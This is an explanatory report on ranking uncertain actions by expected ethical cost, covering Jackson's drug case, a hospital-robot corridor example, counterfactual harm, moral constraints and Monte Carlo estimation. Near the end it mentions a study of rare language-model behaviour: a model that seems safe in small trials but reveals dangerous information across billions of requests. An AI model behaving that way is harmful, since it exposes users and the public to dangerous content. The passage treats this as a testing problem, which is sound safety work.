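# Expected ethical cost: ranking actions when their outcomes are uncertain

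## What expected ethical cost is

Expected ethical cost is a number for ranking actions whose results are uncertain. To calculate it for an action, an agent (such as a doctor, a government department or a robot) lists the possible results, gives each a number for how morally bad it would be, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. The agent prefers the action with the lowest total.

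The method is a form of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In the usual version, better outcomes have higher utilities, and the agent should choose the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. An ethical cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so both versions rank actions identically.

Moral philosophers have often argued about cases without uncertainty. In the trolley problem, one person will certainly die if the trolley turns, and five if it does not. Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that principles drawn from such cases are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and a rule against killing innocent people does not specify how small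 that risk must be for the drive to be permissible.

### Terms and formula

The calculation starts from a *state*, written s, which is a description of the situation that holds everything needed to predict what may come next. For a doctor choosing a treatment, the state would include the diagnosis, the patient's allergies and the drugs at hand. The doctor can take one of several *actions*, and each action a may lead to any of several *successor states*, written s′. A *transition model* is a rule giving the probability of each successor state for each state and action. The notation is P(s′|s,a), read as "the probability of s′, given s and a", and for any one action these probabilities add up to 1. The *ethical cost* C(s,a,s′) is a number for how morally bad it is to arrive at s′ from s by way of a. Higher is worse. The formula is:

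Expected cost of a in s = Σ P(s′|s,a) × C(s,a,s′)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the successor states s′". The philosopher Feldman (2006) warns in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that the word "expected" can mislead, because it does not refer to the amount that anyone expects to get. An action that costs 0 or 10 on the toss of a fair coin has an expected cost of 5, though its actual cost is never 5.

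The cost depends on both the action and the successor state because how a result comes about can matter morally. A death that follows a reckless prescription may count as worse than the same death from an untreated disease. A forum post, *Ethical Choice under Uncertainty*, also includes both in its formula and describes the extreme case in which the cost depends on the action alone. Every possible result of an action then has the same cost, so the probabilities don't affect the expected cost, and actions are judged without regard to their results.

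In computer science, the same ingredients make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a decision problem defined by states, actions, a transition model and costs or rewards. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) show how close this is to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. They begin with the rule that the best action is the one whose consequences have the greatest value. Because the world may contain real randomness, they replace that value with an expected value. They then include later steps, multiplying the value of each by a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate result counts, and at 1 all future times count equally. Finally, they have the agent choose a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each state, instead of a single action. With a finite set of states and actions, the result is a standard MDP. MDPs use recursion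 to extend the one-step formula above to many steps.

### The drug case

Frank Jackson's 1991 paper "Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection" gives a now classic example of why an agent should weigh all the possible results. (Donald Regan had described a case with the same structure in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.) Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jackson wrote only that drug A was "very likely" to bring relief, but treating the relief as certain, as several later authors do, simplifies the arithmetic.

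Suppose that a complete cure has an ethical cost of 0, partial relief a cost of 10 and death a cost of 1,000, and that drugs B and C are equally likely to be the lethal one. Then:

- Drug A: 1 × 10 = 10
- Drug B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500
- Drug C: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

Jill should prescribe drug A. A simpler rule, such as aiming for the best possible outcome, would wrongly lead her to choose B or C, because only they can bring a complete cure. Either choice would carry an even chance of killing the patient, who only has a rash.

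Choosing by the most likely outcome works little better. At even odds neither B nor C has a most likely outcome, but suppose Jill had evidence that drug B was 90% likely to be the cure. B's most likely outcome would then be a cure at cost 0, which looks better than A's 10. Yet B's expected cost would be 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, ten times that of A. With these figures, B has a lower expected cost than A only when the chance of death is below 1 in 100. The rule fails because it ignores every outcome except the most likely one, however bad the others are.

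Jill ought to prescribe drug A even though it is certain not to be the best choice, since either B or C would do better. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take the central point of Jackson's case to be that it refutes a related suggestion, that Jill should do whatever is most likely to be the best act.

The verdict does not depend on one set of figures. Other authors have assigned their own numbers to the case, stated as values, so higher is better. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011), Holly Smith's critique of Michael Zimmerman's work, includes Zimmerman's numbers.

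| Figures used by | Complete cure | Partial cure | Death | Expected value, safe drug | Expected value, each risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | 100 | 90 | −100 | 90 | 0 |
| Feldman | 100 | 75 | −100 | 75 | 0 |
| Zimmerman, in Holly Smith | 50 | 40 | −100 | 40 | −25 |

The safe drug wins by a wide margin with each set of numbers. The numbers are only illustrative, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but it does show that a rough idea of the stakes is enough to settle a case this lopsided.

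### The view that only the actual outcome counts

Some philosophers hold that what an agent ought to do depends on what would in fact happen. On this view, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, even though she cannot tell which it is. The dispute is more than a century old. Broad (1914) contrasted Bertrand Russell, whose theory of right action took probable consequences into account, with G. E. Moore, who thought rightness depended wholly on actual results.

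Peter Graham gives a modern defence of the actual-outcome view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his main example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez find a lost wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the light will come on and nothing else will happen, but somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Defenders of the view say that flipping the switch would be wrong, which most people at first find absurd. The defenders reply that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy. Someone who takes another person's identical jacket by an honest mistake has violated that person's rights, but nobody should resent them for it. Philosophers call this blameless wrongdoing, and flipping the switch would be a far more terrible case of it. Chen would even deserve blame for refusing to flip the switch.

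The usual reply is that a moral theory must be able to guide choices, and that Jill cannot follow the instruction "prescribe the drug that will cure him". Graham answers that a person can take the actual-outcome theory's verdict on each possible result, apply a sensible theory of decision to those verdicts, and act on the conclusion. That would be using the theory, in the same way that people use deductive logic alongside any moral principle. This is a fair answer, but in giving it Graham concedes most of what matters to somebody who has to choose. Jill still needs a theory of decision to get from the possible results to an act, and expected cost is the obvious candidate.

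Zimmerman wanted a stronger conclusion, that the act with the best expected value is the obligatory one. He argued that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug while knowing that it is not actually the best. He concluded that prescribing it cannot be wrong, so the actual-outcome view must be false.

Holly Smith shows that the same argument would refute Zimmerman's own view. In Smith's example, a doctor named Harry has no probabilities for the results of two treatments, each of which might leave the patient without the use of a hand. A reliable colleague tells Harry that giving no treatment does not maximize expected value. A conscientious Harry might still withhold treatment to avoid the worst harms, even though Zimmerman's view counts doing so as wrong. Smith concludes that the argument is defective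 and cannot establish any single account of obligation.

Smith's objection succeeds against the argument but does not affect the advice to Jill. The journal article *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do* (2008) offers one compromise, which is that people ought to do what maximizes actual value but ought to try to do what maximizes expected value. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call an act once its result is known. When choosing, the agent does not know the result and needs some way to weigh the possibilities.

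### The corridor example

A second case has smaller stakes and longer odds. A hospital robot is carrying medicine to a ward when it meets a frail patient in a corridor. It has three actions:

- WAIT until the patient has gone by. The medicine arrives late, at a certain cost of 1.8.
- DETOUR by another route. The cost is 1 or 2, with equal probability.
- PASS the patient. With probability 0.99 nothing bad happens and the cost is 0. With probability 0.01 the patient comes to harm, for example in a fall, and the cost is 100.

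These numbers were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. None of them come from a study of hospital robots.

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost | Worst possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| DETOUR | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| WAIT | 1 × 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Expected cost ranks PASS first, DETOUR second and WAIT third. The *margin* between two actions is the difference in their expected costs. It is 0.5 between PASS and DETOUR and 0.3 between DETOUR and WAIT.

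The formula ranks the only option that risks disaster first in the corridor case, although it favoured the one option without that risk in the drug case. The method is the same, but the chance of disaster has dropped from one half to one in a hundred, the disaster's ethical cost is a tenth as large, and the safe alternatives have an ethical cost because the medicine arrives late.

Many people will still feel that the robot should wait. An agent that ranks actions by expected cost alone is *risk-neutral*, meaning it treats a 1% chance of a cost of 100 the same as a certain cost of 1. Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can rank the same three actions differently.

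The example is also very simplified. A real robot could slow down, speak to the patient or call a nurse, and each of those actions could have more than two outcomes. Feldman raises this objection to the whole method. He counts at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, so a real Jill would have well over a million options, counting doses and combinations. He defines a possible outcome as a complete way the world might go, so each option has thousands of outcomes, perhaps infinitely many. Jill would need a value and a probability for each one. Feldman concludes that expected utility is even harder to work out than actual utility, though its supporters had offered it as the practical alternative.

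Many consequentialists avoid part of this difficulty by separating the standard that makes an act right from the procedure people use to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares the standard to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. This distinction does not help anyone who intends to do the calculation, as a robot's designer might. The designer must first shorten the list of actions and outcomes to a manageable length, and anything left out cannot affect the ranking, however bad it is.

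### Three kinds of uncertainty

The robot's figure of 0.01 is open to different kinds of doubt, which need different remedies. *Outcome uncertainty* is the uncertainty that remains even if the transition model is exactly right. If exactly one pass in a hundred harms a patient, the robot still cannot tell whether this pass will. The formula accounts for this by weighting each result according to its probability.

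*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the probabilities are right. Perhaps the engineers tested the robot on healthy volunteers, and the true figure for frail patients is several times higher. Philosophers and economists sometimes similarly distinguish "risk", where the relevant probabilities are precise and accessible, from "uncertainty", where they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this distinction is not always clear.

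Writers disagree about which probability is the right one to use. Card and Smith define their expected value with the true probability, which no agent can look up. Other writers use the agent's own degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence supports. These last two differ when someone is careless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that the meat is rotten. Bob believed the meal was safe, but he could easily have seen the danger if he had been paying attention. An agent that relies only on its own beliefs can therefore calculate a low expected cost because it failed to check for danger.

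*Moral uncertainty* is doubt about which moral view is correct. Two people might agree on every probability in the corridor but disagree about whether a patient's fall is 100 times as bad as an outcome with a cost of 1, or whether a robot may trade a patient's safety against prompt delivery at all. Better data on falls would not settle their disagreement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill treat moral uncertainty as a separate problem and consider it unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to it. This report covers outcome uncertainty and model uncertainty, and holds the moral view behind the costs fixed.

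## Putting a number on how bad an outcome is

The corridor example gives an injury to the patient a cost of 100 and a detour a cost of 1 or 2. A designer could use other numbers without affecting the robot's choice. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does multiplying every cost by the same positive number. If each cost C becomes kC + b, where k is greater than 0, then:

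New expected cost = k × (old expected cost) + b

Taking the expectation leaves the constant unchanged because the probabilities for each action add up to 1. With k = 10 and b = 5, the expected costs of PASS, DETOUR and WAIT change from 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8 to 15, 20 and 23, so their order stays the same. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so "twice as bad" has no fixed meaning on the scale. The cost of the long detour is twice that of the short one before the change (2 against 1) but not after it (25 against 15). For plans with several steps, the designer must add the constant once to each plan's total, because adding it at every step would penalize longer plans.

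Ordering outcomes from best to worst is not enough to rank the actions. Suppose the designer raises the cost of the injury from 100 to 200. The outcomes stay in the same order, but the expected cost of PASS rises to 0.01 × 200 = 2.0, which moves PASS from first place to last. PASS ties with DETOUR when the injury's cost is 150 and with WAIT when it is 180. To decide whether the robot should pass, the designer only needs to judge whether the injury's cost is above or below 150.

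The sizes of the gaps between outcomes therefore need a meaning. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them one by linking the numbers to choices between gambles. Setting the injury at 100 means judging a 1% risk of it to be exactly as bad as an outcome rated 1 that is certain to happen. If the injury were set at 200, a 0.5% risk would be that bad. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that any preferences satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rationality fit such a scale. Only the scale's zero point and unit can be chosen freely.

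A hypothetical tuberculosis case shows what happens when somebody uses rank positions as if they were costs. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, list six outcomes, from a cure without side effects to death within a year. With costs of 1 to 6 in that order, their three options come out as follows:

| Option | Possible results | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 5/6 latent infection (3), 1/6 death (6) | 3.5 |
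| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cure with side effects (2), 1/2 extensively drug-resistant disease (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cure without side effects (1), 5/6 multidrug-resistant disease (4) | 3.5 |

The three options tie because the costs are evenly spaced. If we raise the cost of death from 6 to 12, death is still the worst outcome, but the expected cost of no treatment rises to 4.5 while the other two options stay at 3.5.

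### Harm events and severity scales

The simplest ethical cost is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. When the probability of harm is p, the expected cost is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so minimizing expected cost is the same as minimizing the probability of harm. In the corridor, PASS scores 0.01 and the other two actions score 0. Nobody has to judge how bad an injury is, but a bruise counts as much as a death and the late medicine doesn't count at all, so the robot would never pass the patient, however urgently the ward needed the medicine.

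A severity scale gives different grades of harm different costs. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, published one that treats a single death as equivalent to 10 major injuries, 200 "Class 1" minor injuries or 1,000 "Class 2" minor injuries. If a death costs 1, the injuries cost 0.1, 0.005 and 0.001. Suppose that passing a patient carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major injury and a 1 in 100 chance of a Class 1 minor injury. The expected cost is:

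0.00001 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00016

Major injuries contribute 0.0001 of that total, more than deaths and minor injuries combined. Engineers working on automated driving often replace the list of grades with a formula that estimates severity from the physics of a crash.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

A severity scale gives a death the same cost whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a cost that depends only on survival is the same for both. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would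 otherwise have lived.

Their definition compares the actual outcome with the outcome under a *default action*, here giving no treatment. In terms of costs:

Harm = the larger of 0 and (cost of the actual outcome − cost of the outcome under the default)

Expected harm is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen under both actions. If death scores 1 and survival scores 0, expected harm is the probability that the patient dies but would have survived under the default. That probability is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Treatment 2, since half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated.

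The same method gives an expected benefit of 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the improvement in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that minimizes ordinary expected cost is therefore willing to cause extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To discourage this trade, Richens and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the expected harm, where λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. With λ = 1, the total cost is 0.2 for Treatment 1 and 0.3 for Treatment 2.

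They also applied the penalty to a dose-response model of the drug aripiprazole, which earlier researchers had fitted to data from randomized trials. Lowering the dose from the most effective level could reduce expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. The result comes from a model, not a trial of the lower dose, but it shows that counting harm separately can change a decision with little loss of effectiveness.

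*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An outcome is harmful only if it falls below that level and the agent's action caused it. The amount of harm is how far the outcome falls short of the default utility or of what the alternative action would have brought, whichever shortfall is smaller.

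In one of their cases, harm and plain disutility rank two actions differently. A doctor can keep a patient stable on medication, with a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery has a 90% chance of a full cure, with a utility of 1, and a 10% chance of death, with a utility of 0. If disutility is measured as the loss from full health, medication has an expected disutility of 0.5 and surgery 0.1, so surgery is better. But suppose the patient has lived with the medication for years, so that 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then causes no harm, while surgery has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so minimizing harm favours medication.

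If the default is full health instead, minimizing harm favours surgery again. Choosing the default is thus a moral judgement that can decide the case, and the two groups disagree about how to make it. Beckers and colleagues object that when the default is no treatment, a doctor who refuses to treat anybody harms nobody. They prefer to take a cure as the default and to compare each treatment with all the alternatives. On their analysis, Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients and Treatment 1 harms 16%. The figure for Treatment 1 is lower than its 20% death rate because Treatment 2 would have saved only four-fifths of the patients who die.

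Their objection is strong against an agent that only minimizes harm, but weaker against the penalty Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts the deaths that treatment would prevent. Withholding treatment has a cost of 0.5 and Treatment 2 has a cost of 0.2 + 0.1λ, so withholding treatment looks better only if λ is above 3.

Counterfactual harm is also hard to measure. No patient can both receive a treatment and go without it, so even a perfect trial shows only how many people recover in each group, not which individuals would have done better in the other. In the tuberculosis case, the trial results imply only that between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment.

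Sawant and Stensrud use the case to show that minimizing the probability of counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A hospital that started with no treatment and adopted each apparent improvement in turn would end up with one that looks worse than no treatment. The circle arises because the default changes with each comparison. Keeping one default throughout gives each treatment a single harm score and removes the circle, but the hospital still has to choose the default.

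### Values promoted or violated

An ethical cost can also come from the values that an action respects or violates in producing its result. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) start with a list of values and mark each as positive, negative or neutral for the agent. Prudence might be positive and dishonesty negative. Each transition from one state to the next then promotes each value, demotes it or has no effect on it.

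The model keeps four separate counts. Promoting a positive value causes good, and promoting a negative value causes harm. Demoting a negative value repairs harm the agent did earlier, and demoting a positive value undoes earlier good. The agent first finds the policies with the least harm, and only then picks the one among them that does the most good. Their example has three policies:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Rank |
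|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Red does the most good but comes last. Green repairs one of its two harms, and would tie with Blue if repair cancelled harm completely. To prevent this, Stojanovski and colleagues still count a small fraction of the repaired harm, so that an agent cannot excuse a harm by planning to repair it later.

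The model sets no exchange rate between harm and good, but it does set one between different harms, because every negative value counts as 1. A minor discourtesy therefore weighs as much as a serious betrayal if each promotes one negative value. The paper leaves a hierarchy of values to future work.

### Adding a cost or setting a constraint

A robot also has a task, such as delivering medicine quickly. One way to combine the two is to add the ethical cost to the task's cost and minimize the sum, as in the corridor example, where delay and injury are measured on one scale. The other is to treat ethics as a constraint that limits the policies the robot may use to do its task.

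Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, argue for the constraint. They give two reasons against changing the objective: a small adjustment can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and blending a task with an ethical theory forces a conversion between things that may have no common measure. Their optimization problem is:

Maximize V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

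Here V^π is the expected value of policy π for the task alone. The *moral principle* ρ classifies each policy as moral or immoral, and the system picks the best policy for the task from the moral ones. They give three simplified examples of such a principle:

- Divine command theory: the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- Prima facie duties: the expected total penalty for neglecting duties must not exceed a tolerance τ.
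- Virtue ethics: in each state, the policy must choose an action that a moral exemplar took there.

The principle based on duties caps the expected ethical cost. In the corridor, suppose the task is to minimize delay and the constraint is that the expected cost of injury must not exceed 0.5. PASS has an expected injury cost of 1.0, so the constraint rules it out and the robot takes the detour. Now suppose a fire door is stuck, and both safe actions would have a delay cost of 50. The robot would still not pass, although it would if it minimized the sum of the costs, since 1.0 is far below 50. Under the constraint, no amount of delay can justify exceeding the ethical limit, which is an advantage if the limit is right but a defect if the medicine is urgent.

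Constraints still need numbers. With a tolerance of 1.5, the robot may pass the patient if an injury is scored at 100 but not if it is scored at 200. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) even writes act utilitarianism as a constraint that requires each action to come within a tolerance of the greatest total expected value for everyone affected.

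Svegliato and colleagues tested their approach on three simulated driving tasks. They measured the "price of morality", which is how much task value a system loses by following its moral principle. Forbidding only hazardous driving, such as speeding, reduced task value by about 15% to 20% compared with the unconstrained policy. The strictest virtue-based principle, which also kept the car off highways and away from crowded places, reduced it by between 30% and 94%.

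In a user study, seven planning and robotics experts built the same driving system twice, once with a moral constraint and once by editing the objective. With the constraint, every policy met the moral requirements and was optimal for the task, and development took 24 minutes on average. With the edited objective, most policies failed at least one of these two tests, and development took 45 minutes. This is some evidence that constraints are easier to get right, but the study was small, and the requirements suited the method because they were already worded as constraints. They allowed one kind of risky driving at most once in expectation and another kind never.

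Sometimes no policy satisfies the constraint, so the optimization problem has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable*. They advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to extend the decision model or adjust the ethical requirements if that is safe. In the corridor, a rule against both any risk of injury and any late delivery would exclude all three actions. A developer can revise the system, but a robot that encounters this problem beside a patient still has to choose an action, because standing still is the same as WAIT. Minimizing a cost always identifies a least bad action from a finite list, but a designer who uses a constraint also needs a fallback rule, such as choosing the action with the lowest expected violation.

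### Whether one number can cover injuries and deaths

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) objects to judging all outcomes by a single number. If an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which the paper says does not match intuition. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has made a similar criticism, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates by comparing a holiday in Hawaii with an apple. The holiday is clearly worth more, but it is unclear how much more, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 does not bring the two any closer.

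The objection about injuries holds only if ten injuries are ten times as bad as one, which expected cost does not require. The formula needs a number for the outcome "ten people injured", but that number can be anything. For example, the cost of n injuries could be 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The cost would then be 10 for one injury and about 65 for ten, and it would stay below 100, the cost of a death, however many people were injured.

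This scale also has odd results. Forty-four injuries would have an ethical cost slightly above 99, making them worse than a 99% chance of a death. The forty-fifth victim would add only about 0.1 to the total, a hundredth of what the first added. Someone who thinks that each victim matters equally would have to reject the scale and accept that some number of injuries outweighs a death.

People also seem to make such trades. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which five million people with headaches each drive out to buy medication, at a one in a million risk of dying on the way. On average, five of them would die, yet few people think the trips are wrong. Most of the same people would deny that any number of headaches is worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat the familiar risk of driving as if it were zero, which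 would explain the conflict. If that is right, the case shows how people respond to small probabilities but doesn't settle how many headaches are as bad as one death.

One reply to the objection is to keep the costs separate, as a vector. In the corridor, each action could have an expected delay cost and a probability of injury: (0, 0.01) for PASS, (1.5, 0) for DETOUR and (1.8, 0) for WAIT. DETOUR *dominates* WAIT because it is better on one count and no worse on the other, so the agent can discard WAIT without comparing delays with injuries. But neither PASS nor DETOUR dominates the other, and Ecoffet and Lehman point out that such methods find the efficient trade-offs without determining which one to use.

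*Lexical priority* does determine a choice. The agent compares actions on the most important count first and looks at the next only to break ties, as in the Ethical MDP above. Kolker and colleagues' 2023 system includes a version with "utility classes", where anything in a higher class outweighs everything in the classes below. This fits the intuition that no number of apples equals a holiday. With uncertain outcomes it becomes extreme, because the robot would accept any delay to avoid a one in a billion chance of injury. Since nearly every real action carries some tiny risk of injury, exact ties would be rare, and the lower classes would hardly ever affect the decision. Absolute prohibitions face the same difficulty when a violation is only probable.

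Institutions that have to compare safety records use published weights. In a decision on railway safety targets, the European Commission (2009) defined a measure that counts one serious injury as "statistically equivalent to 0,1 fatalities", the ratio that Kolker and colleagues find unintuitive. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, still uses the measure to compare Britain with the rest of Europe in *Common safety indicators, 2024* (2026).

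Anyone can inspect published weights, and using them stops designers from choosing figures that give a convenient answer. But publication does not show that ten serious injuries are as bad as one death. RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) reports that the British rail industry changed its injury categories and weights in January 2021, mainly to match new categories in the accident-reporting regulations. A robot using the industry's weights might have ranked its actions differently after the change, even though the injuries themselves were no better or worse.

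## Computing expected cost over one step and many

The calculation in the corridor example covers a single action, but real decisions usually lead to further ones. A doctor who waits for a test result must choose a treatment afterwards, and a robot that takes a detour may meet another patient on the way. To compare whole courses of action, an agent can split each one into its next step and everything that follows.

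Let H be the *horizon*, the number of steps that the calculation covers, and let t count the steps from 0. A policy π gives an action π(s,t) for each state and time. Write J^π(s,t) for the expected cost of following π from state s at time t until the horizon. Nothing after the horizon counts, so J^π(s,H) = 0. At every earlier time:

J^π(s,t) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [C(s,a,s′) + J^π(s′,t+1)], where a = π(s,t)

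This is the one-step formula with one addition. Each successor state now brings the cost of arriving there plus the expected cost of carrying on from there. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the agent takes the cheapest action at each point:

J*(s,t) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) × [C(s,a,s′) + J*(s′,t+1)]

These are the Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. They assume that a plan's total cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. The best plan must then continue in the best way from whatever state its first step leads to, because a better continuation would lower the total.

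Each equation gives the costs at time t from the costs at time t+1, so the calculation runs backwards. The agent first works out the best action in every state with one step left, then uses those results to work out the best action with two steps left, and so on back to the present.

### The Lost Insulin problem

Kolker and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, use a case that is small enough to solve by hand. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away. In each hour that Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6, and if he survives he faces the same choice again. Stealing the insulin has four possible results:

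- Both live (probability 0.6).
- Hal dies because the insulin is not enough (0.15).
- Carla dies without her insulin (0.15).
- Both die (0.1).

Each death costs 10. The theft itself costs nothing in this version, although Kolker and colleagues later add a rule against stealing and judge the options in hindsight.

With one hour left, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and stealing costs 5, so Hal should steal. With two hours left, stealing still costs 5, because the model assumes that no further cost follows the theft. Waiting has an expected cost of 6 for the first hour, plus a 0.4 chance that Hal survives to choose again, when his best option is to steal at a cost of 5. The total is 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so he should steal at once.

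| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 | 5.0 |
| Wait, looking one hour ahead | 0.6 × 10 | 6.0 |
| Wait once, then steal | 6 + 0.4 × 5 | 8.0 |
| Wait for both hours | 6 + 0.4 × 6 | 8.4 |

Stealing ranks first at either horizon, but by different margins. For an agent that looks one hour ahead, the margin is 1. Over two hours, it is 3 against waiting once and then stealing, and 3.4 against waiting throughout. This difference can change the decision if the theft itself has a cost. If that cost is 2, an agent that looks one hour ahead would refuse to steal, while one that looks two hours ahead would still steal, at a total of 7 against 8.4 for waiting throughout.

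Changing the horizon can also reverse the ranking, even when the costs stay the same. Suppose the hourly risk of death were 0.4 instead of 0.6. With one hour left, waiting would cost 4 and stealing 5, so Hal should wait. With two hours left, waiting throughout would cost 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so he should steal. The best action in the same state depends on how much time remains, so the policy must depend on t as well as s.

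The length of a step matters too. For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues expand the case to 200 minutes in ten-minute steps but keep the 0.6 chance of death per step. Hal's chance of surviving an hour of waiting is then 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, down from 40%. To keep the original hourly risk, the chance of death per step would have to be about 0.14.

### Estimating the cost by sampling

Backward calculation requires a complete list of states and probabilities. Engineers often have a simulator instead. They can run it many times under each policy and average the costs, which is called the *Monte Carlo method*. Each run follows a single path, so they don't have to list all the paths.

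The average will differ from the true expected cost by chance. The typical size of the difference is the *standard error*:

Standard error = σ / √N

Here N is the number of runs and σ is the standard deviation of the cost across runs. For PASS in the corridor, the mean cost is 1 and the variance is 0.01 × 99² + 0.99 × 1² = 99, so σ is about 9.95. To get the standard error down to 0.25, half the margin between PASS and DETOUR, the engineers need (9.95 / 0.25)², or about 1,600 runs. They need only four runs for DETOUR, because its cost is always 1 or 2.

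A smaller test of PASS can easily give a misleading estimate. In 100 runs, the chance of seeing no injuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the engineers would then estimate the cost of PASS as 0. The chance of exactly one injury, which gives the correct estimate of 1, is also 37%. In the remaining 26%, they would see two or more injuries, estimate a cost of at least 2, and rank PASS last.

Estimating the probability of a rarer harm takes far more runs. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) shows that estimating a small probability p with a relative error of r takes about 1/(p × r²) samples. A one in a million event therefore needs about 100 million samples for an error of 10%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for Go2, a four-legged robot. At that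 rate, one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average. Estimating the rate with an error of about 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 280,000 runs.

A system with many users will eventually produce harms that its tests were too small to reveal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of an AI language model that responds safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. They extended this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts are reliable only if the trend continues and users ask the kinds of question that were in the test.

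### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes the rare harm common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The engineers draw each run from a changed distribution q instead of the true distribution p, and multiply its cost by p/q, the ratio of the run's probability under p to its probability under q. Runs that q makes more frequent count for less, so the average is still correct.

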